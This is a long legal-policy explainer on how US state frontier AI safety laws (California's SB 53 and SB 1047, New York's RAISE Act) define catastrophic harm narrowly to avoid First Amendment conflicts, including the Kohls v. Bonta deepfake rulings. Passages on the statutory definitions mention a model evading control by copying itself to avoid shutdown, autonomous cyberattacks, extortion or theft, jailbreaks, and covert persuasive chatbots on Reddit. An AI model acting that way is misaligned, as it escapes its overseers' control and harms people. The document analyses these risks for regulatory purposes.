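# Drafting frontier AI safety bills to exclude content and speech regulation

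## Frontier AI laws and the free-speech rules they must respect

Frontier AI safety laws impose duties on companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Congress has passed no such law, so the existing US laws are state laws. Their duties concern catastrophic harms, such as a biological weapon built with a model's help or a large cyberattack that a model carries out on its own. They do not cover biased answers, misinformation or offensive output, although chatbot users encounter these problems most often. Leaving them out makes the laws less likely to conflict with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits government regulation of speech. This is one plausible reason for the omission, but a narrow bill is also easier to pass and cheaper to comply with.

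### The laws and whom they cover

California's frontier AI law came first. Governor Gavin Newsom approved Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a more demanding predecessor, SB 1047. The law took effect on January 1, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025; Tran, *Governing Frontier AI*, 2025).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) took longer to pass. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature still had to pass, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, as the law firm Wiley Rein (2026) reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Commentary from 2025 describes an earlier, rather different version. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example,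 compares SB 53 with a version of the RAISE Act that covered developers spending more than $100 million on computing power. The amendment replaced that threshold with California's. Illinois is the third state with a frontier law.

In both the California and New York statutes, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A foundation model is one that learned from a broad data set, has general-purpose output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Under the text of SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

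A large frontier developer is a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue. The statutes name no companies, but the lobbying over SB 53 suggests which ones have the most at stake. Tran lists OpenAI, Meta and Google among the bill's opponents and Anthropic as the only major developer that openly supported it.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and publish summaries of the assessments they make under it.

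If a bill sets its thresholds by computing power and revenue, a company can tell whether the law applies to it without anybody reading what its model writes. SB 53, in AGORA's copy, directs California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to aim for ones that people outside the company can verify.

### What the First Amendment restricts

The First Amendment forbids Congress from abridging the freedom of speech, and the Fourteenth Amendment extends the prohibition to the states. The prohibition binds only governments, so a state may well violate the First Amendment by ordering a company to keep its chatbot from discussing a subject, even though the company can make that decision itself without violating anyone's First Amendment rights.

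Companies have free-speech rights, which cover speech that a government demands as well as speech that it forbids. Sokhansanj and Arnold, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026) that a law requiring a company to publish information about its products therefore regulates the company's speech. Lawyers call this compelled speech. It is important here because SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require publication and reporting.

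Courts are especially suspicious of content-based rules, which apply to speech because of its subject or message. For example, a ban on using loudspeakers to talk about elections is content-based, but a limit on their volume is not. Courts are even more suspicious of content-based rules that favour one opinion over another. A law requiring someone to say something specific usually counts as content-based too, because it dictates the words.

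Judges then measure the law against one of three tests.

- Strict scrutiny is the default for content-based rules. The government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest, and few laws survive.
- The Central Hudson test, named after a Supreme Court case, applies to commercial speech such as advertising. The government must show that its interest is substantial, that the law directly advances it, and that the law goes no further than necessary.
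- The Zauderer test, also named after a Supreme Court case, applies to compelled commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. The disclosure need only relate reasonably to a substantial government interest without being unduly burdensome, and most laws that courts judge this way survive.

The test a court applies often determines the outcome, and courts have not settled which test applies to AI disclosure laws. In June 2026, an appeal by Elon Musk's company xAI against a California law on training data was still pending.

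A prior restraint is a government order or licence requirement that stops speech before it is published. Courts have traditionally tolerated prior restraints less readily than damages or fines imposed after publication. A bill that required developers to get a licence before releasing a model would invite an argument about prior restraint, unlike a bill that required them to report accidents afterwards.

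### California's election-deepfake laws in court

Two other California statutes show what can happen to an AI law that does regulate content. Both dealt with election deepfakes, which are realistic audio or video generated or altered by computer to show events that never happened.

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political satire under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement for Vice President Kamala Harris in which an AI-generated copy of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labelled the video as parody, according to the case page of the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him (*Kohls v. Bonta* (2024)). Elon Musk shared the video on his platform X, where his post drew more than 100 million views. Two days later Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that manipulating a voice in an ad like this one "should be illegal". The preliminary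 injunction order in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) describes this exchange. On September 17, 2024, Newsom signed two bills, AB 2655 and AB 2839, and Kohls sued within minutes. X Corp., the video platform Rumble and the satirical site The Babylon Bee later filed their own challenges.

AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million users in California to take down certain "materially deceptive" election content within 72 hours of a report, label other such content, and answer users' reports within 36 hours. Judge John Mendez of the federal district court in Sacramento ruled against the law from the bench on August 5, 2025, and entered judgment on August 20.

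The judge based his ruling on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a federal statute that protects online services from liability as publishers of what their users post and overrides conflicting state laws (lawyers call this preemption). According to X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), he reasoned that taking content down is a publisher's decision, that adding a label resembles editing, and that the reporting duty depended on the removal and labelling duties. He expressly left the First Amendment claims undecided, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) records.

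AB 2655 is a weak guide to how a frontier AI law would fare, because Section 230 covers information that somebody else provides. An AI developer seeking that protection would first have to persuade a court that the model's output was somebody else's information.

California appealed on September 19, 2025. It mainly argues that AB 2655 leaves platforms no editorial discretion and so does not treat them as publishers. X Corp. replies that Section 230 forbids states to remove a publisher's discretion. Kohls, Rumble and The Babylon Bee also want the Ninth Circuit appeals court to hold that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. That would be a second ground for upholding the judgment. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute listed no decision as of August 2026. X Corp.'s brief treats AB 2655 as the law at issue,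 and it is less clear whether California has also contested the ruling on AB 2839.

That second ruling, of August 29, 2025, does rest on the First Amendment. AB 2839 applied to people who made or spread deceptive audio or video. It prohibited content that falsely showed a candidate doing or saying something, if the content was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It had a similar rule for false depictions of election officials, ballots and voting machines. Anyone who received such content could sue.

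In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found the law content-based because it singled out speech about candidates and elections. He also found that it discriminated by viewpoint, since it punished deepfakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. He found that it discriminated between speakers as well, because candidates could post deepfakes of themselves with a disclaimer, and broadcasters and websites were exempt from damages. A challenger might make the same speaker-discrimination argument against a frontier law, which also sorts companies into classes. The state would presumably answer that computing power and revenue reflect a developer's models and resources and have nothing to do with its part in public debate.

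California argued that AB 2839 fell within fraud and defamation, which the First Amendment has never fully protected. Mendez disagreed because fraud requires that someone relied on the lie or suffered an injury, while AB 2839 required only a likelihood of harm. The law also let almost anyone sue, whereas only the person whose reputation suffered can sue for defamation. Mendez noted that the Supreme Court has protected even some deliberate falsehoods.

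Both sides agreed that the law had to satisfy at least strict scrutiny. Mendez accepted that California has a compelling interest in honest elections and that deepfakes threaten it, citing the 2024 robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. But the law failed the second part of the test because it was not narrowly tailored. California already had laws on defamation, copyright and privacy. It could have limited the new law to false statements about when, where and how to vote, or to speech that actually interfered with voters. It could also have allowed only injured candidates to sue, or paid for public education. The state had not shown that any of these would be inadequate.

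The exception for satire did not make AB 2839 constitutional, because satirists had to add a disclaimer in type so large that it would have filled the screen on many videos. Mendez treated this requirement as compelled speech, applied strict scrutiny again, and wrote that the disclaimer "would kill the joke". He also held the law unconstitutionally vague. California's lawyers had been unable to tell him whether the Harris video violated it.

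This decision came from one trial judge, and other courts need not follow it. The case also concerned political satire, which gets about as much protection as any speech, and a judge might be far more willing to uphold a law about instructions for making a nerve agent. Still, the state lost even though the judge agreed that the danger was real, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a serious enough danger will excuse a content rule.

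### The drafter's problem

The court treated Kohls's video as his own protected expression even though he had used an AI-generated voice. A state therefore cannot count on avoiding the First Amendment by arguing that a machine produced the words. A frontier bill that required developers to stop their models from producing "dangerous misinformation" would have much the same defects as AB 2839. It would target speech for its message, let the state decide what was true, and restrict speech that was only likely to cause harm.

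Safety laws normally regulate likely harm before it happens. Building codes do this, and SB 53 requires companies to assess risks that may never occur. Mendez objected to this approach where the law regulated publication. A drafter who wants to keep the approach has to attach the duties to something other than publication. The frontier laws attach them to the scale of training and to the risk of mass casualties or very large property damage.

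Frontier AI laws still involve speech. They mostly require developers to publish information. One of the routes to catastrophe they list is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a language model gives that help in words. Drafters therefore have to reduce the danger from systems whose main product is text without making any developer's duties depend on the ideas in that text.

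## How the scope was narrowed, from SB 1047 to the laws in force

California's frontier AI legislation left out misinformation and bias almost from the start. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. By March 20 the bill dealt only with mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million and comparably severe threats to public safety, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Over the next two years, legislators in California and New York raised the thresholds for coverage and dropped many of the duties and penalties originally proposed. There were no rules about political or offensive content to drop, so the bargaining explains the laws' light requirements much better than it explains why they don't regulate speech.

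### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the bill as of June 2024 required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", the bill's term for the catastrophes it listed.

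Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, install reasonable safeguards, and make the model's actions traceable as far as reasonably possible. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it commercially. From 2028 the developer would also need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor. Companies that operated very large computing clusters had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

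A court could impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. It could also order the developer to delete the model, but only if harm had occurred or public safety was in imminent danger.

### The objections and the veto

Opponents mostly argued about vagueness, cost and open-source software. An early version of the bill required developers to determine, before training, whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities, and to certify the answer under penalty of perjury. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that a developer who could not rule out such capabilities could still train the model if it took precautions.

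Wiener nevertheless dropped the perjury penalty on August 15, 2024, along with a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic had suggested removing the division, and Wiener told Lawfare that he was "not wedded to" it. *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024) reports that the Assembly then passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9.

The dispute over open-source software was harder to settle. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards with a little retraining. SB 1047 made the original developer responsible for some of these altered copies. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* gives the example of Meta, which had trained its Llama models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks and bomb-making but probably could not stop others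 from undoing that training. Meta's only way to comply might have been to keep the weights private.

The venture capital firm a16z warned that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development", Fortune (2024) reported. A coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) called the bill's liability rules incompatible with open-source software. Another letter to Wiener, on the website of the House Science Committee Democrats, objected to the shutdown requirement, arguing that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model its developer could switch off.

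Wiener denied that the bill would hurt open-source developers. Transformer's *Wiener*, a report on a town hall event, quotes him as saying that it covered only the "absolute largest models". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added that developers would need to shut down only the copies they controlled. This answered the worry about the shutdown requirement but did not solve Meta's problem, because developers still had to take reasonable steps to keep altered copies from causing a critical harm.

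Most of these critics were defending innovation and competition rather than free speech, although releasing model weights is also a kind of publication. One trade group, the Chamber of Progress, did make the constitutional argument in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, calling the bill an "unconstitutional prior restraint" on code and predicting a First Amendment lawsuit. Writers in Lawfare defended this kind of restriction, arguing that the state may regulate weights for what they do rather than for what they express. Because SB 1047 was vetoed, no court had to decide the question.

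The Chamber of Progress objected to limits on creating and releasing software. A legislature could have addressed this objection, at least in part, by removing the release ban, as SB 53 later did. Leaving misinformation out of the bill would not have helped, because the objection was unrelated to whether a chatbot may repeat a political falsehood.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring how people used a model, since it would apply strict rules to even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted regulation based on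 better evidence about where AI capabilities were heading, but agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe.

Newsom's veto message does not list free speech among his reasons for rejecting SB 1047. In it, he praises the legislature for sending him bills on current risks, including "the spread of misinformation and deepfakes". Twelve days earlier he had signed the two election-deepfake bills that Judge Mendez later struck down. As a political document, the message may omit some of his motives, but it gives no sign that he saw SB 1047's avoidance of speech regulation as a point in its favour.

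### The working group and marginal risk

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on regulating frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group, which published its final report on June 17, 2025.

The report advised policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to that already posed by older technologies such as search engines. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of September 11, 2025, illustrates the idea with biological weapons. A search engine might lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens. A frontier model could add to that danger by combining the information and guiding the person through making a new pathogen.

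The idea was older than the report. The March 2024 version of SB 1047, Wiener's first bill, counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The working group later gave legislators an authoritative reason to take this approach.

Legislators did not follow all of the report's advice. The report called third-party risk assessment essential, but SB 53 does not require audits. It also cautioned against basing coverage on a company's general properties, since a small company can build a dangerous model, but SB 53 includes a revenue threshold.

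### How SB 53 changed in 2025

SB 53 started out much weaker than SB 1047, letting developers choose their own precautions as long as they published and followed them. In July 2025 the Assembly privacy committee tried to strengthen it. According to the committee's earlier *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), dated July 16, Wiener agreed to yearly independent audits from 2030 and to fines of up to $10 million for repeated, knowing violations that created a serious danger. The committee compared a company that assesses itself to a student who grades their own exam. It also added a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare smaller companies, a figure Anthropic had recently mentioned in its proposal for transparency rules.

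Most of this was gone by September 5.

| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the full duties | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Releasing a model despite an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No ban; developer publishes its reasons for release | No ban; developer publishes summaries of its risk assessments |
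| Independent audits | From 2028 | From 2030 | None |
| Highest fine | 30% of development cost | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who can change the thresholds | A new state division | The attorney general | The legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in September that the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, described the result as a law weakened by tech industry lobbying, which is compatible with the committee's account. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still wanted further amendments, although the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

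Some of the September changes reduced the bill's effect on speech. The new text excluded risks from a model outputting information that the public can already get, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model. It protected developers who made a false statement about risk in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from using models inside the company, and could send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead.

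The business coalition had already asked for changes similar to these three, but not for the First Amendment reasons a lawyer might have given. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in July, the coalition asked for the definition of catastrophic risk to exclude "publicly available data", so that the bill would focus on dangers specific to advanced AI. It wanted the ban on false statements to cover only intentional or reckless ones. It also warned that detailed disclosures would help attackers, much as a bank would by posting the positions of its security cameras online.

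The same letter proposed excluding federal operations and harms to which the model did not materially contribute, and the September text excluded both. The coalition failed to get blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats removed altogether. The sequence suggests that industry pressure led to the exclusions, but it does not prove that this letter caused them.

Legislators also clarified that a fall in share value does not count as property damage. Without that exclusion, an AI failure that cut a company's market value by $1 billion could arguably have qualified as a catastrophe.

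Another September change narrowed SB 53's cyberattack provision. The July text had covered models that could "conduct or assist in" an attack, but the September text covered only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The change matters when a model supplies only ordinary text. In 2024 Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, quoted by the Chamber of Progress, imagined a hacker who writes all his own malicious code but asks a chatbot for a polished email to trick the staff of a wastewater plant. Ball feared that the chatbot's developer could face a perjury investigation under SB 1047. Under the September text of SB 53, the attack would probably fall outside the definition because a person directed it.

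### New York's bargain

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still changing. According to California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the RAISE Act carried fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat offences. The committee also wrote in its July analysis that the act required third-party audits. The September analysis repeats most of the comparison but omits that claim, so the July description may have come from a superseded draft.

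Newsom had already signed SB 53 when Governor Hochul signed the act in December. She had negotiated changes that brought in California's thresholds but kept New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

Industry groups had long wanted consistent rules. In 2024 the coalition against SB 1047 told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a "patchwork" of inconsistent laws would fracture US regulation. A company already preparing to comply with SB 53 would prefer the same thresholds in New York. This preference may have influenced Hochul, but that is an inference.

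The bargaining does not seem to have been about which subjects the law should cover. As early as July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the two states' bills defined the risks similarly.

### Stated and inferred motives

In its 29-page analysis of September 11, 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains the choice of harms by marginal risk, saying that each listed capability would once have required expert knowledge. The analysis does not mention the First Amendment.

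Yet the same analysis treats propaganda as a serious danger of frontier models. It cites research finding that chatbots can be more persuasive than people, especially when they have personal information about their audience. It also describes an experiment in which researchers secretly placed chatbots on Reddit, where the bots posed as real people and tried to change users' minds on contentious subjects. The committee warned that such manipulation could undermine democratic institutions if it became widespread, but the bill does not address it, and the committee does not explain why.

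The requirement of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, does more to exclude persuasion than the marginal risk test, since manipulating voters need not cause either. Marginal risk alone does not explain the exclusion, because a chatbot that adapts its arguments to each listener does something a search engine does not, so persuasion could pass the working group's test. The strength of the evidence does not explain the narrower scope, since the committee wrote that deepfakes and bias had already caused real-world harm, while experts still disagreed about the danger of losing control of AI.

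The bill's supporters gave several reasons for its design:

- Wiener said in 2024 that SB 1047 would "not address all of AI's risks and harms" but was a necessary step.
- Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, said that the bill addressed risks for which the working group had found growing evidence: AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.
- Encode Justice, which sponsored both bills, said that SB 1047 promoted practices that leading companies already followed.
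- Anthropic made a similar point about SB 53 and preferred its disclosure duties to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.
- Economic Security California Action, another sponsor of both bills, stressed the market power of a few large companies when it argued for SB 1047.

None of these statements, as the committees quoted them, mentions free speech or censorship. People do not state every motive in a letter of support, and a committee has little reason to discuss a content rule that a bill does not contain. But SB 53 compels companies to publish information and forbids some false statements. Both provisions raise First Amendment questions, which the committee would probably have discussed if it had been examining the bill with them in mind. The Senate Judiciary Committee did not discuss the First Amendment in its 2024 analysis of SB 1047 either, although that bill could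 have blocked the release of a model.

A simpler explanation is the sponsors' interests. One sponsor of SB 1047 was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The affiliated Center for AI Safety organised a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Its allies in the legislature could concentrate on catastrophe because other members were handling other problems. The Senate committee's list of related bills includes measures on algorithmic discrimination, labels for AI-generated content and the disclosure of training data.

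Some drafters may still have wanted to avoid a fight over speech. The Chamber of Progress had threatened one in 2024, and SB 53 omitted the release ban that provoked the threat. Judge Mendez struck down AB 2839 on August 29, 2025, one week before the September amendments to SB 53. That ruling gave legislators a good reason to keep misinformation out of the bill, but it cannot be why they originally left it out. SB 1047 already had its short list of catastrophes in March 2024, six months before Newsom signed the deepfake laws.

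## Writing the definition of catastrophic harm

Most duties in SB 53, including the frontier AI framework and the published risk assessments, depend on its definition of "catastrophic risk". The ban on false statements applies only to statements about catastrophic risk or the framework. A developer can therefore claim what it likes about its chatbot's political leanings, or publish nothing about them, without violating SB 53. New York and Illinois have since copied the definition almost word for word.

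Under the enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
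- It acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk has to meet all of these conditions, but summaries of the law sometimes obscure this. The Future of Privacy Forum, for example, lists the casualty threshold and the three behaviours as alternatives joined by "or". If they were alternatives, a chatbot that bypassed its developer's filters to tell an offensive joke might pose a catastrophic risk by evading control, even though nobody was hurt.

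### Foreseeable risk and material contribution

The word "foreseeable" excludes harms that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, and "material" excludes risks too small to matter. SB 53 defines neither word and sets no minimum probability. Two careful developers might estimate the same 1 in 10,000 chance that a model will help someone release a pathogen and still disagree about whether the risk is material. In practice, companies are the first to decide, because a large developer has to describe in its framework the thresholds it uses to determine which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

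Two earlier bills defined a "critical harm" as the catastrophe itself and addressed probability in a separate ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that Newsom vetoed, and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as first passed. SB 53 has no release ban, so its definition has to include the probability.

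"Materially contribute" is a fairly loose test of causation. The model presumably has to play a significant part in the disaster, but a person or another program can play a bigger one. If a terrorist used a chatbot to book a hotel room, the chatbot's developer would not be a material contributor. The early draft of SB 1047 that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed had a comparative test, which might give a different answer in some cases. For example, if an attacker gets useful help from a chatbot but could easily have hired an expert instead, the chatbot contributes to the attack without making it much easier.

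The first RAISE Act had a stricter test for harm that another person inflicted. Such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer could have prevented or reduced the harm through reasonable changes in design, security or safety procedures.

This test would have helped keep persuasion out of the law. Under it, if someone read a chatbot's inflammatory essay and then attacked a crowd, the developer could usually argue that the attack was not a probable consequence of releasing the model. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops the test and only leaves a developer free to argue that someone or something else may be responsible. Current laws therefore rely much more on their lists of model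 behaviours to exclude harm from persuasion.

### Counting casualties and damage

SB 53's casualty threshold is more than 50 people. The natural reading of the text counts deaths and serious injuries together but does not combine casualties with property damage. The table shows how the thresholds work, assuming that in every case the model did one of the three things on the list.

| What happens | What counts | Above the threshold? |
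|---|---|---|
| 51 people die in one incident | 51 casualties | Yes |
| 30 people die in each of two incidents | 30 casualties, twice | No |
| 20 people die and 35 suffer serious injuries in one incident | 55 casualties | Yes |
| 40 people die and equipment worth $900 million is lost in one incident | 40 casualties; $900 million | No |
| An incident destroys $1.2 billion of equipment | $1.2 billion | Yes |
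| An incident cuts a company's share value by $2 billion | Nothing | No |
| An incident destroys $900 million of equipment and cuts share value by $2 billion | $900 million | No |

The single-incident rule probably matters more for speech than either numerical threshold. A chatbot's bad medical advice could kill thousands of people over several years, but SB 53 would not count this as a catastrophe because each death would be a separate incident.

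SB 53 has a single-incident rule, which SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act lacked. Under the first RAISE Act, whose threshold was 100 people, three incidents with 40 casualties each could arguably have counted as a critical harm. SB 53 excludes all three. One incident with 70 casualties would meet SB 53's threshold but not the first RAISE Act's. In July 2025, SB 53 had a threshold of more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

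SB 53 does not define an incident, which could make large frauds difficult to classify. Suppose a model, acting on its own, tricks one company's finance department into sending it $1.1 billion. That is plainly one incident. If the model instead takes $5,000 from each of 250,000 people, the total is $1.25 billion, but a court would have to decide whether the campaign was one incident or 250,000. SB 1047 avoided this problem for cyberattacks by covering a "series of cyberattacks" as well as a single one. A drafter could adapt that phrase, or count related acts within a fixed period as one incident.

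The statute does not define "serious injury" either. Elsewhere it uses "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury", so a lawyer could argue that "serious injury" on its own includes psychological harm. That reading would bring the law closer to regulating distressing content, although more than 50 people would still have to suffer serious harm in one incident. Adding "physical" to the definition would rule it out.

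SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year. SB 53 does not adjust its $1 billion threshold, so it will gradually cover smaller disasters. At 3 percent inflation, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $744 million buys today.

Some reporting duties have much lower thresholds. A developer must report a loss of control that causes even one death or bodily injury. If a loss of control had caused either 30-death incident in the table, the developer would have to report it, even though neither incident is large enough to be a catastrophe.

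### The closed list of model behaviours

A disaster far above the thresholds can still fall outside SB 53, because its list of behaviours is exhaustive. Of the three items, the one on weapons deals most directly with information that a model gives to a person, and it raises its own free-speech questions. The other two mainly concern what a model does.

SB 53's item on cyberattacks and crimes applies only when no human meaningfully oversees the model. Under SB 1047, it was enough that human oversight was "limited", which might have included cases where a person approved an AI agent's actions without reading them. Under SB 53, such approval could make it harder to show that the item applies, because the statute does not explain what makes oversight meaningful.

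This condition excludes most crimes in which a person uses a model as a tool. If a bomber used a chatbot's advice on ordinary explosives to kill 60 people, the attack would be excluded because the weapon is not on the list, a human directed the attack, and the chatbot did not escape anyone's control. The list therefore excludes some mass killings as well as harmful opinions and false statements.

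SB 53 names only four crimes: murder, assault, extortion and theft. These replaced a much broader category. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act covered any crime in the state's penal code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, as well as soliciting or aiding such a crime. Penal codes include several crimes that people commit mainly by speaking, such as making criminal threats and inciting a riot, and SB 53's shorter list excludes most of them.

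The shorter list also excludes some accidents. If a model ran a factory so carelessly that a tank exploded and killed 60 workers, the older texts could have covered the explosion, because a grossly negligent human manager might be guilty of involuntary manslaughter. SB 53 lists murder but not manslaughter, so it would probably not cover the explosion unless the model had also evaded control.

Under SB 53, a court would consider whether a model's conduct would be a crime if a human had done it, so no one has to prove that a model can commit a crime. This test is hard to apply to murder, which depends partly on the killer's state of mind, because the statute gives no guidance on what state of mind to attribute to the hypothetical human.

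People usually commit two of the listed crimes with words. Extortion means obtaining something by threats, and theft by false pretense, which SB 53 expressly includes, means obtaining property through a lie that the owner believes. A model could commit either crime entirely by email. But neither crime depends on the subject or the opinion expressed. A lie about an invoice or a political candidate qualifies as theft only if it tricks someone into handing over property.

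SB 53 is easier to defend under the First Amendment than AB 2839, the election-deepfake law that Judge Mendez refused to treat as a fraud law. Theft by false pretense, which SB 53 covers, requires that the victim give up property because of the lie, and AB 2839 had no such requirement. Courts have also long allowed states to punish genuine threats, even though threats are speech.

The name a bill gives a crime can change what the law covers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, includes "fraud" in its list of crimes, but the Illinois statute refers to theft by false pretense. Fraud is broader and can include misleading investors or voters. A drafter who copied the summary instead of the statute might accidentally extend the law to lies that affect share prices or elections.

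Evading control is the vaguest item. It does not require a crime, and the statute does not define it. It clearly seems to cover a model that copies itself to another company's servers to avoid being shut down. Whether it covers a jailbreak, in which a user prompts a model to break its developer's rules, is less clear. A jailbroken model is following its user's instructions but not its developer's, and SB 53 refers to the control of the "developer or user".

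If jailbreaks count as evading control, a model could in principle evade control just by writing something its developer had forbidden. The text would still have to contribute to a disaster above the thresholds, so an offensive answer would not qualify as catastrophic harm. A drafter could remove the doubt by stating that a model does not evade control merely by producing output that violates its developer's content policy.

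### The exclusions

SB 53 excludes three kinds of risk, which concern the federal government, combinations of software, and information that people can already get elsewhere. A separate provision excludes losses in share value.

The exclusion for lawful federal activity keeps the state from treating federal operations as catastrophes. For example, a federal agency might let a frontier model carry out a cyberattack that destroys more than $1 billion of an enemy's equipment. Without the exclusion, the model's developer might have to assess that risk and publish a summary. The exclusion does not cover unlawful federal operations or anything done by state police or foreign governments. Under a separate clause, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal entity.

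The software exclusion covers harm from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. If a criminal gang's malware shuts down a hospital network and uses a frontier model only to translate the ransom note, the malware causes the damage, so the model's developer should not have to treat the attack as a catastrophic risk of its model. The exclusion is redundant because the main definition already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure a company whose model other firms build into thousands of products.

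The provision on share value excludes the fall in share value but still counts other damage from the same incident. If a cyberattack destroys $1.2 billion of equipment and investors then sell the company's shares, the equipment alone puts the incident above the threshold. The provision also refers only to lost value, so if a model stole $1.1 billion worth of shares, the theft would probably still cross the threshold.

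The equity exclusion matters for speech because falling share prices are probably the easiest way for words alone to cause a billion-dollar loss. A false report that a large company is about to fail could cut its market value by billions of dollars in a few minutes, without any physical damage. The first RAISE Act counted damage to "rights in money or property" and had no equity exclusion, so shareholders could have argued that their losses counted.

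The provision does not mention bonds or cryptocurrencies. SB 53 defines property to include intangible property, so someone could argue that a collapse in a cryptocurrency's price is a loss of property. The list of behaviours would still exclude a collapse caused by an ordinary false rumour. To close the gap completely, a drafter could exclude all losses that result only from a change in market price.

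### How the state definitions compare

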